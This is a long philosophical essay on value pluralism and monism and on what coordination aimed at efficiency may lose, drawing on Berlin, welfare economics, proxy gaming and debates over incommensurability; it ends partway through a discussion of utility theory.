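# Value pluralism and what is lost when coordination aims at efficiency

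## The argument and the ideas it uses

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, such as liberty, fairness, friendship and knowledge, that do not reduce to one another or to a single higher value. Value monism, the opposite view, holds that there is one basic value, such as well-being, and that everything else is valuable because of it. Philosophers have mostly debated the two views as a question in ethics, but the dispute also has practical implications. Markets, public administrations and automated systems coordinate people's actions to increase some measured output, and a measure that tracks one value may leave out others. Critics of such systems use pluralism to explain what is lost.

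The philosopher and historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin (1909–97) made an early connection between value pluralism and coordination aimed at efficiency. His *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969), the text of his 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford, opens with the thought that political theory thrives on disagreement about the ends of life. Berlin argued that once people agree on ends, only technical questions of means remain, which "experts or machines" could settle as engineers or doctors settle their arguments. He had in mind thinkers who hoped for this. The French social theorist Saint-Simon wrote of "replacing the government of persons by the administration of things", and Marxists expected the state to wither away. Berlin thought the hope mistaken because he denied that all human ends could fit together in a final harmony.

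Even if people agreed on a list of ends, they could not leave politics to technicians. Two town councillors may both want fast roads and quiet streets, and still have to decide how much quiet to give up for speed. The question becomes technical only once somebody has set the rate at which one is traded for the other. A measure of output sets such a rate, whether or not anyone has argued for it.

### Values, and the claim that there are several

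A value is something worth having, doing or respecting, and it is basic if it is worthwhile for its own sake. Most people value a friend in this way, whereas a commuter values a bus ticket for the journey it buys. The term "value" is neutral between schools of ethics. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) explains, someone who thinks morality consists of principles can ask how many basic principles there are, and someone who thinks in terms of goods can ask the same about goods.

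Nearly everyone accepts that many different things are valuable. The philosopher G. E. Moore did too, but he held that all good things share one property, goodness, in varying amounts. The encyclopedia calls this kind of view non-foundational pluralism. Foundational pluralists go further and claim that there are several basic values, with no single value or property underlying them all. The argument against efficiency starts from this foundational claim.

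People often confuse pluralism with relativism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* recounts Berlin's picture of the relativist as a person who likes white coffee, meets another who likes black, and concludes that neither preference is better. Applied to ethics, that attitude makes human sacrifice a matter of taste. A pluralist thinks instead that people can recognise real worth in lives they would not choose, so someone who puts family first can still feel the appeal of Gauguin's devotion to painting. The coffee example is imperfect, since a drinker of white coffee can understand the other preference perfectly well, but how many values there are and whether values are objective are still separate questions. The distinction matters here because a relativist would count the disappearance of a value as a loss only from the viewpoint of people who happened to prize it,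 while a pluralist of Berlin's kind would say that something good has gone.

Political pluralism is a view about how far a state may restrict people's freedom to live by their own values. Some of its defenders, including Berlin, base it on the claim that values are plural, but it can be defended without that claim. A monist who believes that only happiness matters could favour toleration because they think tolerant societies are happier.

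Pluralism is also different from the fact that people disagree. Two monists can disagree completely, one holding that pleasure is the only good and the other that obedience to God is. Larmore (1994), in *Pluralism and Reasonable Disagreement*, distinguishes the two ideas and calls the political philosopher John Rawls's use of the word "pluralism" misleading. Yumatle, in *Pluralism*, similarly distinguishes cultural diversity as a sociological fact from a deeper philosophical view about the diversity of values. Persuasion could in principle end disagreement, but on the pluralist view a person who agreed with every neighbour about everything would still face choices in which having one good thing means giving up another.

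### Efficiency, coordination and measurement

Efficiency means getting the most of a stated output from given resources, so what counts as efficient depends almost entirely on which output somebody has stated. Economists use the word in several senses.

Productive efficiency concerns a single producer. If one bakery makes a hundred loaves with the same flour, labour and oven time that its neighbour needs for ninety, the first bakery is more efficient. In 1957 the economist Michael Farrell worked out how to measure this. As Grifell-Tatjé and Lovell explain in *Farrell's technical efficiency measurement* (2004), he separated technical efficiency (not wasting resources) from allocative efficiency (choosing the right mix of resources, given their prices) and combined them into one measure of cost efficiency. Governments now use his methods to monitor public services, which has been controversial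 in the UK, and the World Health Organization has applied them to its members' health care systems.

One allocation of goods is Pareto superior to another if nobody is worse off under it and at least one person is better off. An allocation is Pareto efficient if no feasible allocation is Pareto superior to it. Two children who swap sandwiches because each prefers the other's have made a Pareto improvement. The idea is attractive largely because everyone can consent to such a change. But many allocations can be Pareto efficient at once, including very unequal ones, and the criterion cannot rank them. It also cannot rank two situations when moving from one to the other helps one person and hurts another. *The Economic Approach to Law*, a textbook, points out that most interesting questions of legal policy involve changes of this kind, such as stricter gun laws, which burden legal owners and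 may protect victims of accidents and violence.

Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a looser test in 1939. A change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead. The textbook's example is a change that gains one person $500 and costs another $400. The $100 surplus makes the change Kaldor-Hicks efficient even if the winner pays the loser nothing. Cost-benefit analysis applies the same reasoning, adding up gains and losses in money and approving any change with a net gain. By this standard, a café should have its pavement terrace if the terrace is worth more to the customers than the noise costs the tenant upstairs.

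Kaldor's own example was the 1846 repeal of the English Corn Laws, a change that harmed landowners and helped people who bought bread. Feldman, in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, quotes him as saying that whether the landlords should actually be compensated was "a political question", on which an economist could hardly pronounce as an economist. Kaldor drew the line between technical and political questions in much the same place as Berlin did.

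Feldman explains why this approach uses money to add up gains and losses. Most modern economists hold that a person's preferences reveal an order, not a strength, and that no one can compare satisfaction across people. Money is observable and comparable, so a dollar counts the same whoever gains it. These two assumptions are hard to reconcile. In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky showed that the Kaldor-Hicks test can approve a move from one situation to another and then approve the move back.

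Coordination means fitting many people's actions together, by agreement, command, price, score or custom. Motorists coordinate when they all keep to the same side of the road. Prices do something similar among strangers. In Friedrich Hayek's account of the price system, which Dourado summarises in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, a buyer needs to know that something has become scarcer, but not why.

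Optimisation is any process, planned or unplanned, that keeps selecting whatever scores higher on some measure. A restaurant that drops its slowest-selling dish every month is optimising its menu for sales, even if the owner has never thought of it that way. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) counts sexual selection among animals as optimisation without a planner, because potential mates choose whichever display attracts them most.

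A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what people actually value, as an exam grade stands in for learning. John and colleagues give the example of Hanoi in 1902, where French officials who feared plague paid first for dead rats and then, when the corpses piled up, one cent for each tail. Residents delivered thousands of tails. Soon rats without tails were running about the city, and some residents had begun to breed rats for the bounty. When the scheme ended, the breeders released their now worthless rats, and the rat population surged.

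Besides gaming of that sort, proxies diverge from their goals because people have limited time and money to build them, and because some of what people care about lies in the future. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* gives the example of scientific journals, whose editors would like to know whether a finding will replicate before they accept it, but cannot.

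An omitted value is something people care about that the measure does not count. The philosopher John Tasioulas, in *To the shoemakers and the ship-builders* (2025), contrasts cancer diagnosis with criminal sentencing. In diagnosis, accuracy may matter most, so patients have little reason to mind whether a doctor or an AI tool provides it. An automated judge might sentence more consistently and with less bias than a human judge, but there is a strong intuition that defendants would lose accountability and empathy, neither of which a consistency score measures.

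### The argument in four premises

The case against coordinating for efficiency runs as follows.

1. Basic values are plural.
2. Coordinating people for efficiency requires a common measure.
3. Optimising a measure erodes the values it omits.
4. Gains on the measure do not make up for those losses.

The conclusion is that coordination for efficiency sacrifices things of value.

Berlin supported plurality by appealing to ordinary experience, in which people have to choose between ends that seem equally ultimate. Plurality alone does not show that a measure must omit something, since an index might weigh every value. To show that, pluralists also need to claim that no single scale can rank all the options. One argument for this claim is the small improvement argument, in which slightly improving one of two options still does not settle which is better.

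The economist Ludwig von Mises gave the classic reason for thinking that efficiency needs a common measure. In *The Impossibility of Economic Calculation under Socialism* he imagined a director who wants to build a house. The possible methods use different materials and kinds of labour, take different lengths of time and produce buildings that last for different periods. Without a common denominator, the director cannot compare them. Mises was arguing for market prices, but critics of efficiency can accept his point about comparison and still worry about what the denominator leaves out. A common measure is needed once a decision has winners and losers and somebody has to weigh the gains against the losses. A Pareto improvement does not require one, because each person can judge it from their own position.

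John and colleagues provide a general statement for the claim about erosion. They argue that whenever people or processes reward or select on an imperfect proxy, a pressure arises that tends to make the proxy a worse guide to the goal. They add that the failure is often partial, and that the proxy drifts from the goal only where nothing counterbalances the pressure. Their thesis concerns the gap between proxy and goal. The premise also includes the claim that the omitted values themselves shrink, as they would in a school that cut music lessons to make room for test practice.

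The last premise has a weaker and a stronger reading. Berlin held the weaker one. He wrote that someone who gives up liberty to relieve inequality may be right to do so, and that a gain in justice may compensate for the lost liberty, "but the loss remains", because justice is not a kind of liberty. On the stronger reading, the gains are too small or of the wrong kind to justify the losses. The weaker reading is enough to conclude that something of value is lost. The claim that a particular market or scoring system does more harm than good requires the stronger reading to hold in that case.

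Whether basic values are plural and whether a gain in one can make up for a loss in another are philosophical questions, though the stronger reading also requires facts about how large the gains and losses are. The claim about erosion is an empirical prediction about what happens to schools, hospitals or friendships when people pursue a number. A monist could accept it in full and object only that the number measured well-being poorly. The need for a common measure is partly a conceptual matter of what comparison involves and partly an empirical one, since institutions differ in how far they actually run on one measure.

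Tasioulas makes most of this case by criticising what he calls the dominant approach to the ethics of AI. This approach treats the right action as the one that best satisfies people's preferences, and so turns ethics into prediction and optimisation. He argues that governments and companies then substitute wealth for preference-satisfaction because wealth is easier to measure, and overlook values that market demand does not readily capture. He also thinks technocratic decision-making erodes democracy by treating matters of political judgement as matters of expertise, which is close to the danger Berlin described in 1958.

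Although the argument targets efficiency, Berlin included "efficient organization", along with political equality and social justice, among the goods that can conflict with individual liberty. Economists have their own reasons for valuing efficiency. *The Economic Approach to Law* cites Richard Posner's view that wasting resources in a world of scarcity is immoral, and Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell's view that policy should serve only people's well-being, for which they recommend efficiency as often the best practical proxy. A pluralist who follows Berlin must also consider what is lost through inefficiency. If a clinic stops tracking its waiting times, patients may wait longer, and they care about those lost hours too.

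## Whether there are many basic values or one

The case against coordinating for efficiency starts from the premise that there is more than one basic value. A long list of good things is not enough to establish this. In *Two Kinds of Value Pluralism*, Tucker imagines a hedonist, who thinks pleasure is the only basic value, listing everything good and explaining why each entry is there. A happy life, for instance, is on the list because it contains a lot of pleasure. The hedonist needs only this one explanation, however long the list, so the view is monist. Someone who also lists knowledge for its own sake needs a second explanation and is therefore a pluralist.

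Heathwood (2015), in *Monism and Pluralism about Value*, also counts values by the features that make things good. Putting two such features under one label does not make them one value. Suppose a person enjoyed a coffee this morning and learned something from the newspaper. Both experiences were "pleasant or informative", but the coffee was good because it was pleasant, and adding "or informative" does not help explain why.

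### Moore, Ross and Thomson

Moore was a pluralist in that he thought affection between people and the appreciation of beauty are separate goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies him as only a non-foundational pluralist, because he thought these goods share a single property, goodness. A hedonist who values many things as sources of pleasure is also a non-foundational pluralist.

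The difference matters for efficiency. If Moore was right, a perfect measure of policy is at least conceivable, because there is an amount of goodness to measure. Foundational pluralists think there is no such amount, and Tucker counts Berlin as one of them.

In 1930, W. D. Ross combined the two positions. He thought there were several basic duties, such as keeping promises, and that no shared feature made them all duties. He also thought there were several goods, including virtue, knowledge, innocent pleasure, and the matching of pleasure and pain to what people deserve. But he agreed with Moore that goods are good because of a property they share, so he was a foundational pluralist about duties and a non-foundational pluralist about goods.

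Judith Jarvis Thomson denied that all good things share a property of goodness. She argued that everything good is good in some particular way, and that a good fountain pen and a good logic book have no goodness in common. Moore had offered "Books are good" as a possible, though false, answer to the question of what is good. Thomson questioned what the sentence could mean, arguing that some books are bad to read and others are bad for children, but nobody thinks a book is just plain bad.

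If Thomson is right, foundational pluralism follows directly. Tucker (2017), in *The Concept of Intrinsic Goodness*, replies that Thomson attacks a property Moore did not need, a generic goodness that belongs to anything good in any respect. Everything would have this property, since even a thing good in no other respect would be a good counterexample to the claim that everything is good in some respect. Moore was interested in intrinsic goodness, which depends only on what a thing is like in itself, and he wrote that this was only one of the meanings of "good". A pen can write beautifully without being intrinsically good. Examples about pens and books therefore don't settle whether there is one basic value or many, and pluralists need arguments about what people value for its own sake.

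### Regret after the right choice

One such argument starts from the experience of choosing well and still regretting what one gave up. Stocker (1996) restates a version that he and Bernard Williams had each defended earlier. Blum (2023), in *Value Pluralism versus Value Monism*, gives the example of a mayor who decides to build a highway through a forest. She believes the road is best for her constituents, who suffer from traffic congestion, but she regrets losing the forest.

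1. A person who chooses rightly can still reasonably regret the option they gave up.
2. This regret is reasonable only if the rejected option offered something worthwhile that the chosen one lacks.
3. If there were only one basic value, the better option would lack nothing worthwhile that the other offered.

It follows that there is more than one basic value. Heathwood uses milkshakes to show why the third premise is plausible. Anyone who picks a large chocolate milkshake over a medium one gets everything the medium one offered, so it would be odd to regret giving up the medium one. If the road and the forest were merely sources of the same value, the mayor's regret would seem just as odd.

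Hurka (1996) rejects the third premise, although he is a pluralist. In his example, which Hooker (1996) summarises, someone can give either five units of pleasure to A or ten to B. Pleasure is the only value, and giving ten to B is better. But B's ten units do not contain A's five the way a large milkshake contains a medium one, because A gets nothing. Hurka thinks people should divide their feelings between goods in proportion to how good they are, so the chooser should be mainly glad for B and somewhat sorry about A. He says the same of two pleasures in one life. Someone who chooses the greater pleasure of eating bagels can regret missing the lesser pleasure of a philosophical discussion.

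Hurka's critics doubted that a monist could say this. Johnson (1996) asked why someone who wants only the most pleasure should care that the missing five units would have gone to A. Caring because A deserved them would make justice a second value, and caring because A is a friend would do the same for friendship. McIntyre (1996) imagined a reader who rightly expects more pleasure from an Edith Wharton novel than from her short stories, but misses finishing a story in one sitting. A monist can say that the forgone pleasure would have been different, but also has to explain how it would have been better in any respect. Hurka answered that the forgone option in his example would have been better for A. McIntyre objected that judging an outcome by its effect on one person leaves out relevant information. Hurka replied that, if so, pluralists make the same mistake when they regret an option because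 it was better in terms of knowledge.

Stocker argued that Hurka's example is already pluralist, because each person matters separately. A parent who has to spend most of their free time with a sick child can sensibly regret having less for the child's brother, whereas nobody would sensibly regret seeing the film *Fargo* at one cinema when another would have given exactly the same pleasure. Hurka thought this begged the question. On his definition, a theory is monist if it explains the goodness of all good things in the same way, and a hedonist explains the goodness of A's pleasure and B's in the same way.

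Both sides accept that A has missed out, but they disagree about whether A's loss is a moral one. For a monist who counts only total pleasure, A's five units received their full moral weight in the comparison with B's ten, so any remaining regret is just sympathy for A. The regret Williams and Stocker had in mind goes beyond sympathy and includes a sense that the right choice left a moral value unmet. Whether that sense is accurate depends on whether A's pleasure matters morally apart from the total, which is the point in dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an impasse, and more examples of regret are unlikely to resolve it.

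Some monists say instead that people regret only that they cannot have both options. Heathwood points out that a person choosing between milkshakes cannot have both either, yet does not regret missing the medium one. Pluralists also face a difficulty. Johnson notes that someone who wrote the best paper they could may regret another paper they never wrote. If regret always required a different kind of good, each paper would have to be its own kind of good, and the number of values would be endless.

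The argument from regret therefore does not establish pluralism, but Hurka's reply does little to help defenders of efficiency. A monist who accepts it can approve a change that passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, but must still count what the uncompensated losers gave up as a real loss that deserves some regret.

### Goods that outrank any amount of another

John Stuart Mill held that the pleasures of the intellect are higher than those of the body, and that no quantity of the lower can outweigh them. He thought it better to be an unhappy human being than a happy pig. James Griffin made a similar claim about whole lives, that informed people rank some amount of life at a very high level above any amount at a very low one. Pluralists add that if two goods were sources of the same value, enough of the lesser would outweigh the greater. Since some lesser goods never do, they must be valuable in a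 different way.

Monists reply that more of a good thing often adds less and less value. Most people enjoy the fifth doughnut less than the first. Suppose the first doughnut adds one unit of value and each further doughnut adds half as much as the one before. Even an endless supply would be worth no more than two units, so a good worth three units would outrank any number of doughnuts. A single value can therefore produce the pattern Mill described.

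The monist needs the value to shrink quickly, though. If the second doughnut added half a unit, the third a third and the fourth a quarter, each would still add less than the last, but the total would pass three units at the eleventh doughnut. Some pleasures hardly shrink at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a person may enjoy the tenth Johnny Cash song as much as the first. Griffin thought his ranking could hold even when the lesser good never loses its appeal. A monist who relies on diminishing value has to say such a ranking is mistaken.

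But a ranking of this kind would not prove pluralism either, because both goods in Mill's example are pleasures. Heathwood tentatively counts Mill as a monist, since each kind is presumably good because it is pleasure. Blum develops this into what he calls moderate monism, on which pleasure is the only fundamental value but differs in quality as well as quantity. He admits that its defenders need to explain how five units of pleasure in a lifetime's achievement compare with a million units of pleasure in ice cream. He answers that a full understanding of pleasure would settle this, which leaves the question unanswered for now.

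Pluralists can also use diminishing value. Hedden and Muñoz's *Dimensions of Value* describes a view on which a life's overall value is the sum of the square roots of its scores for different values, such as pleasure and meaning. A life that scores 49 on both gets 7 + 7 = 14. A life that scores 100 for pleasure and nothing for meaning gets only 10, even though its raw scores add up to more. The monist explained this kind of pattern with one value, but two values can also produce it, so the pattern cannot show how many values there are.

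### Different ways of valuing

Elizabeth Anderson and Christine Swanton argue for pluralism on the grounds that different responses are fitting for different valuable things. People love their children, respect strangers and preserve old buildings. According to Swanton, a monist can explain these differences only by saying that some things have more value than others, and then the fitting responses would differ only in strength. But respecting someone is not a weaker way of loving them. She concludes that the reasons for these responses are irreducibly plural.

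Anderson uses the example of parental love. Parents who directed their love at an "aggregate child collective" could accept sacrificing one child for a large enough gain to another, and she thinks such parents would misunderstand what it is to love a child. In her view, choosing rationally between goods means giving each its due, which does not generally mean ranking them on a common scale.

The monist can answer that people may honour a single value in several ways. Even if well-being is all that matters, promoting it requires different things of different people. Children do well when their parents love them, for example, while most adults do well when strangers leave them alone. A pluralist will reply that this explains only why the responses are useful, because a father who learned that his love was doing his daughter no good would not conclude that she no longer deserved it.

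That is a good objection to monists who want to maximise well-being, but monism can take other forms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can read Kant as a monist, with a single principle from which all the others follow. A monist of this sort could say that respect for persons requires honesty towards a customer and care towards a child, and also forbids trading one child against another. Anderson's example appears to involve only one kind of value anyway, since both children matter in the same way.

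Her argument is therefore better evidence against adding up and maximising than against monism. It still bears directly on efficiency, because cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses across people in the way she thinks parents should not.

### Satisfying preferences

The form of monism closest to economics is the view that people's lives go better if and only if they get what they want. Heathwood observes that welfare economists often assume it, perhaps because they think it makes welfare easier to measure. The view easily accommodates the variety of things people value. Someone may want hot baths, doughnuts and knowledge, each for its own sake, and rank them differently from one day to the next. There is no need to convert these goods into units of pleasure, since wanting them is what makes them valuable. If the person wants a little knowledge more than any number of doughnuts, the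 knowledge ranks higher regardless of how quickly doughnuts become boring.

Preference theory also avoids a problem that Robert Nozick's experience machine raises for hedonism. The machine is an imaginary device that would give a person convincing, pleasant illusions for the rest of their life. Many people think this life would be worse than an ordinary one, although it contains more pleasure. A hedonist has to explain that judgement away, while a preference theorist can say that people want real friends and real achievements, which the machine does not provide.

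Griffin saw that it is hard to say which desires count, and warned that desire accounts "get plausible only by, in effect, ceasing to be desire accounts". People want some things that are bad for them, and some things only because they have made mistakes. If every desire counts, getting any of these things makes a person's life better, which is hard to believe. A theorist can correct for mistakes by counting only the desires a person would have if they knew the facts. This helps with someone who wants to buy a house without knowing that its foundations are collapsing, but well-informed people can still have trivial or self-destructive desires. To exclude those, the theorist needs a standard of what is worth wanting, and that standard looks like another value.

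He still considered desire relevant. In his view, when people see something as an accomplishment, understanding its worth and wanting it come together, and neither has priority. Peter Railton also defended a link between desire and well-being, arguing that an idea of a person's good would be "intolerably alienated" if that good could fail to engage them at all, even if they were rational and aware. Both what people want and what is worth wanting seem to matter, which is a pluralist result.

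Economists who infer preferences from what people buy avoid Griffin's question by counting people's desires as they are. This is convenient for measurement, but it yields the least plausible version of the view that satisfied preferences are the only thing of value.

### Simplicity, and reasoning with many values

Monists can also say that their theory is simpler. Griffin listed five basic goods: accomplishment, autonomy, understanding, enjoyment and deep personal relations. The list looks arbitrary if a pluralist can't explain why it has these five goods and not others. But if the pluralist names a feature that qualifies each good for the list, that feature seems to be the one thing that makes them all good, and the theory has become monist.

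Patricia Marino denies that explanations with fewer principles are better. She argues that if there are several values, the true explanation mentions several. This is correct, but it does not help someone still trying to find out how many values there are. Heathwood suggests the more useful reply of asking the monist why pleasure, say, is the only good thing. The hedonist may have no better answer than a pluralist has when asked why five particular things are good.

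Pluralists can also use general principles to compare options. Hedden and Muñoz defend the principle that if one option is better than another on one value and at least as good on all the others, it is better overall. This is the Pareto criterion applied to values instead of people, and it likewise cannot rank two options when each is better in a different way. Simplicity therefore favours monism at most as a tie-breaker, if monists can explain everything else as well as pluralists can.

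Many monists accept that people should reason with several values in practice. They distinguish a criterion of right, which states what makes an action right, from a decision procedure, a method for deciding what to do. A monist's criterion might be that the right action produces the most well-being possible. Someone who tried to calculate which action that was before every conversation would probably be a poor friend and so produce less well-being. The monist can therefore advise people to keep their promises and care about their friends without asking each time what good it does.

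If pursuing the one true value directly can defeat itself, an institution that guides its decisions by an imperfect measure of that value has even less reason for confidence. People who believe in a single basic value can therefore accept much of what critics of efficiency say. For example, someone who believes that only well-being matters can consistently oppose running a school by a well-being score.

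To the monist, friendship and honesty matter only for what they contribute to well-being. If friendships disappeared but something else made up for the lost well-being, the monist would say that the world was no worse. The monist also supports reasoning with many values only as long as nobody finds a single score that works better.

### What the pluralist arguments establish

Regret and discontinuity are compatible with both monism and pluralism, and the variety of fitting responses counts mainly against maximising. Pluralists have a simpler and better argument based on comparing cases directly. Ross asked his readers to imagine two states of the universe with equal amounts of pleasure, one in which everyone is thoroughly virtuous and one in which everyone is highly vicious. Most people think the first is better, which suggests that virtue is good in itself. He then imagined two universes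 with equal virtue, one full of intense pleasure and the other full of intense pain. Again the first seems better, so pleasure is good in itself too.

A monist has to say that at least one of these judgements is mistaken. One suggestion is that people confuse reliable means with ends. Virtue usually makes life more pleasant, so people come to think it good even where, as in Ross's example, it adds no pleasure. Another is that believing in the value of such things gave our ancestors an evolutionary advantage. Heathwood warns that explanations like these could discredit every judgement of value, including that pleasure is good. Monists would need a reason to distrust intuitions about virtue that does not apply equally to intuitions about pleasure, and neither suggestion provides one.

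Blum concludes that moderate versions of both monism and pluralism remain plausible, but that pluralists explain somewhat better how different good things are from one another. A selfless act and knowledge of the universe may each bring a distinctive pleasure, but that pleasure is unlikely to be all that makes them valuable. It is more likely than not that several different features make things good.

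Ross's comparisons do not establish foundational pluralism. They show at most that virtue and pleasure are separate goods, and Ross himself thought that both shared the property of goodness. Tucker criticises the pluralist John Kekes for missing this possibility. Kekes argued against hedonism and the preference theory and concluded that values must be incommensurable, but neither argument rules out a view like Moore's.

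The argument against efficiency can begin from the weaker claim that more than one thing is good in itself, whether or not all goods share one underlying property. If knowledge and friendship are good in themselves, a measure that counts only money or output leaves them out. But this claim does not rule out a better measure that gives every good its proper weight.

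## Whether plural values can be ranked on one scale

The second premise of the argument against efficiency is that coordinating for efficiency requires a common measure. Such a measure can give every good its proper weight only if the goods have weights on some scale, and whether they do depends on how values compare. Philosophers distinguish a cardinal scale, which gives the size of the difference between two things, from a ranking, which gives only their order.

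In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2013) describes two kinds of cardinal scale. On the Fahrenheit scale, boiling water is 180 degrees hotter than ice, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is arbitrary. A yardstick has a true zero, so a two-foot stick is twice as long as a one-foot stick. Chang calls values incommensurable if no scale of either kind measures them both. Much of the recent debate instead follows the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good.

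The lack of a cardinal scale is a problem for cost-benefit analysis, which adds and subtracts values. In Chang's example, a government weighs the lives a workplace safety rule would save against the cost of the equipment. If lives and equipment share no unit, the government can't subtract one from the other, but officials could still judge that the safer workplace is better overall, even at that price. People need only a ranking to choose among whole options. If a town can rank three plans for its market square, any numbers in the right order will represent the ranking, whether 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 50 and 900. The more serious worry is that some options can't be ranked.

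### The small improvement argument

Raz imagined a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, where neither career seems better. If the two were exactly equal, a small rise in the lawyer's salary would make law the better choice. Yet few people would say that the rise settles the matter, which suggests that the careers were not exactly equal.

Call the legal career A, the slightly improved legal career A+ and the musical career B.

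1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B.

A and B are therefore not equally good. Since neither is better, they are incommensurable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces similar arguments about preferences to the 1950s. R. Duncan Luce published one in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

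All the comparisons have to be in the same respect, such as goodness as a career. A job can, without contradiction, be better for someone's bank balance and worse for their family life.

The argument is valid, so anyone who thinks every pair of options has a ranking must reject one of the premises. The third premise is hard to reject when the improvement is tiny. Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* describes Katie, who lives in Sweden and is choosing between an expensive trip to see polar bears in Churchill, Manitoba, and a cheaper beach holiday in Florida. If the Churchill trip cost five kronor (about 50 euro cents) more, it would be slightly worse. That increase could decide between the two holidays only if they had been almost perfectly balanced before it.

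### Ignorance and vagueness

One explanation is that people don't know which option is better. Donald Regan defends a view of this kind and holds that all options are comparable. The explanation is plausible for a choice between two careers, since nobody knows how either would turn out.

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, replies with a simpler case. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to them. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea tastes better than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. The drinker seems to know everything relevant, because they are the authority on what tastes better to them. Jeff McMahan objected that the memory of the coffee may fade before the drinker tastes the tea. Chang answered that the same pattern of judgments can arise with two dresses hanging side by side, where the comparison doesn't rely on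 memory.

She also imagines an appointments committee that has read everything two philosophers have written and concludes, after long discussion, that neither is more talented. If Regan's side attributes this conclusion to ignorance, it must say that careful, well-informed people keep making the same mistake, and it should explain why.

Chang concedes that a sceptic could accept the point about coffee and still hold that careers and social policies always have a ranking. That position is consistent, but it offers little help to anyone designing a measure, because officials would still have to choose a rate of exchange between liberty and equality if no amount of study could reveal the correct one.

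John Broome thinks the explanation is vagueness. Some men are borderline cases of baldness, even if we know exactly how many hairs they have, and "better than" has borderline cases too. On his view, one of the three ordinary relations (better, worse or equally good) does hold between the careers, but it is indeterminate which. He supposes that a vague word has many admissible precise meanings, or sharpenings, and that a statement is definitely true if it is true on all of them. The lawyer's career is better on some sharpenings of "better career" and the clarinettist's is better on others, so neither is definitely better.

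Broome originally supported this view with what he called the collapsing principle. According to this principle, if it is definitely false that X is better than Y, but not definitely false that Y is better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. The idea is that Y has an advantage in the comparison, and that this should be enough to make it better.

If the collapsing principle is true, it rules out definite incommensurability. Suppose that the musical career is definitely neither better nor worse than the legal one, nor equal to it, and that it then improves little by little. At some point it will become better. The boundary is surely blurred, so before that point there should be a stretch in which the musical career is definitely not worse but only borderline better. The principle does not allow such a stretch, so Broome concluded that there is no region of definite incommensurability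 between the two careers.

Erik Carlson found a convincing counterexample, which Elson quotes. Alf and Beth are equally good philosophers in every undisputed respect, but Alf is the better rhetorician, and it is unclear whether rhetorical skill makes someone a better philosopher. Beth is definitely not better than Alf, and it is not definitely false that Alf is better than Beth. The principle therefore implies that Alf is definitely better, though the case seems to have no definite answer. Broome himself was persuaded by a different counterexample, from Elson, and has given up the principle as a universal truth in a chapter of *Value Incommensurability*, edited by Andersson and Herlitz.

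The vagueness view does not depend on the principle, though. Elson defends it by arguing that words such as "better" are vague anyway. Nobody can say exactly how much thicker a man's hair must become to make up for losing fifty hairs, or how much excitement makes up for an expensive flight. If the rate of exchange is vague, so is the comparison, and there is no need for a new kind of value relation.

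Chang objects that people can settle a vague case by stipulation, but not a hard choice. Once someone declares a borderline man bald, there is nothing further to investigate, but if a teacher arbitrarily declares one child's finger painting more beautiful than another's, how the paintings compare is still an open question. The stakes in comparing finger paintings are low, so anxiety about them cannot explain the difference.

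Stipulating an answer can settle whether a borderline case is "bald" but not whether it is "beautiful". This difference may come from the subject matter rather than the kind of indeterminacy, since people go on arguing about whether a borderline insult was cruel even after somebody has stipulated an answer. Chang thinks vagueness would explain nothing if stipulation left the question open, but vagueness would still explain why further facts don't help, which is much of what needs explaining.

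### Imprecise equality and parity

Derek Parfit imagined two poets and a novelist competing for a prize. Neither the first poet nor the novelist is worse than the other. The second poet is slightly better than the first, but need not be better than the novelist. Parfit called the first poet and the novelist imprecisely equal. He denied that the imprecision came from ignorance or vague concepts, and thought that someone who knew all the facts would still find it. It is hard to tell exactly what he meant, since he also denied that it was vagueness in the world itself.

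Chang thinks there is a fourth relation, parity, alongside better, worse and equally good. Options on a par are comparable, although none of the other three relations holds between them. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. If the small improvement argument applies to them, neither is more creative and they are not equally creative. To show that they are on a par, Chang must also show that they are comparable, and she uses her chaining argument to do this.

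1. Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad sculptor, is clearly less creative than Mozart, so the two are comparable.
2. A long series of sculptors leads from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, and each differs from the next only slightly and in a single respect.
3. In a series like this, so small a difference cannot make a sculptor incomparable with Mozart if the previous one was comparable.
4. Therefore Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart.

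Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that Chang's reasoning exploits the vagueness of "is comparable with". The reasoning resembles the ancient paradox in which one hair never makes the difference between being bald and not bald, so a man with a full head of hair is bald. Chang anticipated this objection and denied that "comparable" is vague in these cases.

The third step still looks suspicious. A similar argument could begin with Talentlessi being less creative than Mozart, add that a slight improvement never stops a sculptor from being less creative than Mozart, and conclude that Michelangelo is less creative than Mozart too. Nobody who accepts Chang's example would accept that conclusion. She needs a reason to accept that slight improvements always preserve comparability while denying that they always preserve being less creative.

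Vagueness is the simpler explanation, and the arguments for parity as a fourth relation are not strong enough to displace it. The choice between them matters less for measuring value than it seems, because on either explanation the values themselves do not determine a single scale. If the comparison is vague, several rankings are equally admissible, and if the careers are on a par, no ordinary ranking is correct.

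### Completeness and the utility function

Standard utility theory starts from the relation "at least as good as" and assumes that it is complete and transitive. Completeness requires that, for any options x and y, either x is at least as good as y or y is at least as good as x. Transitivity requires that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. If two options are incommensurable, neither is at least as good as the other, so completeness fails. Transitivity can still hold, and the small improvement argument relies on it.

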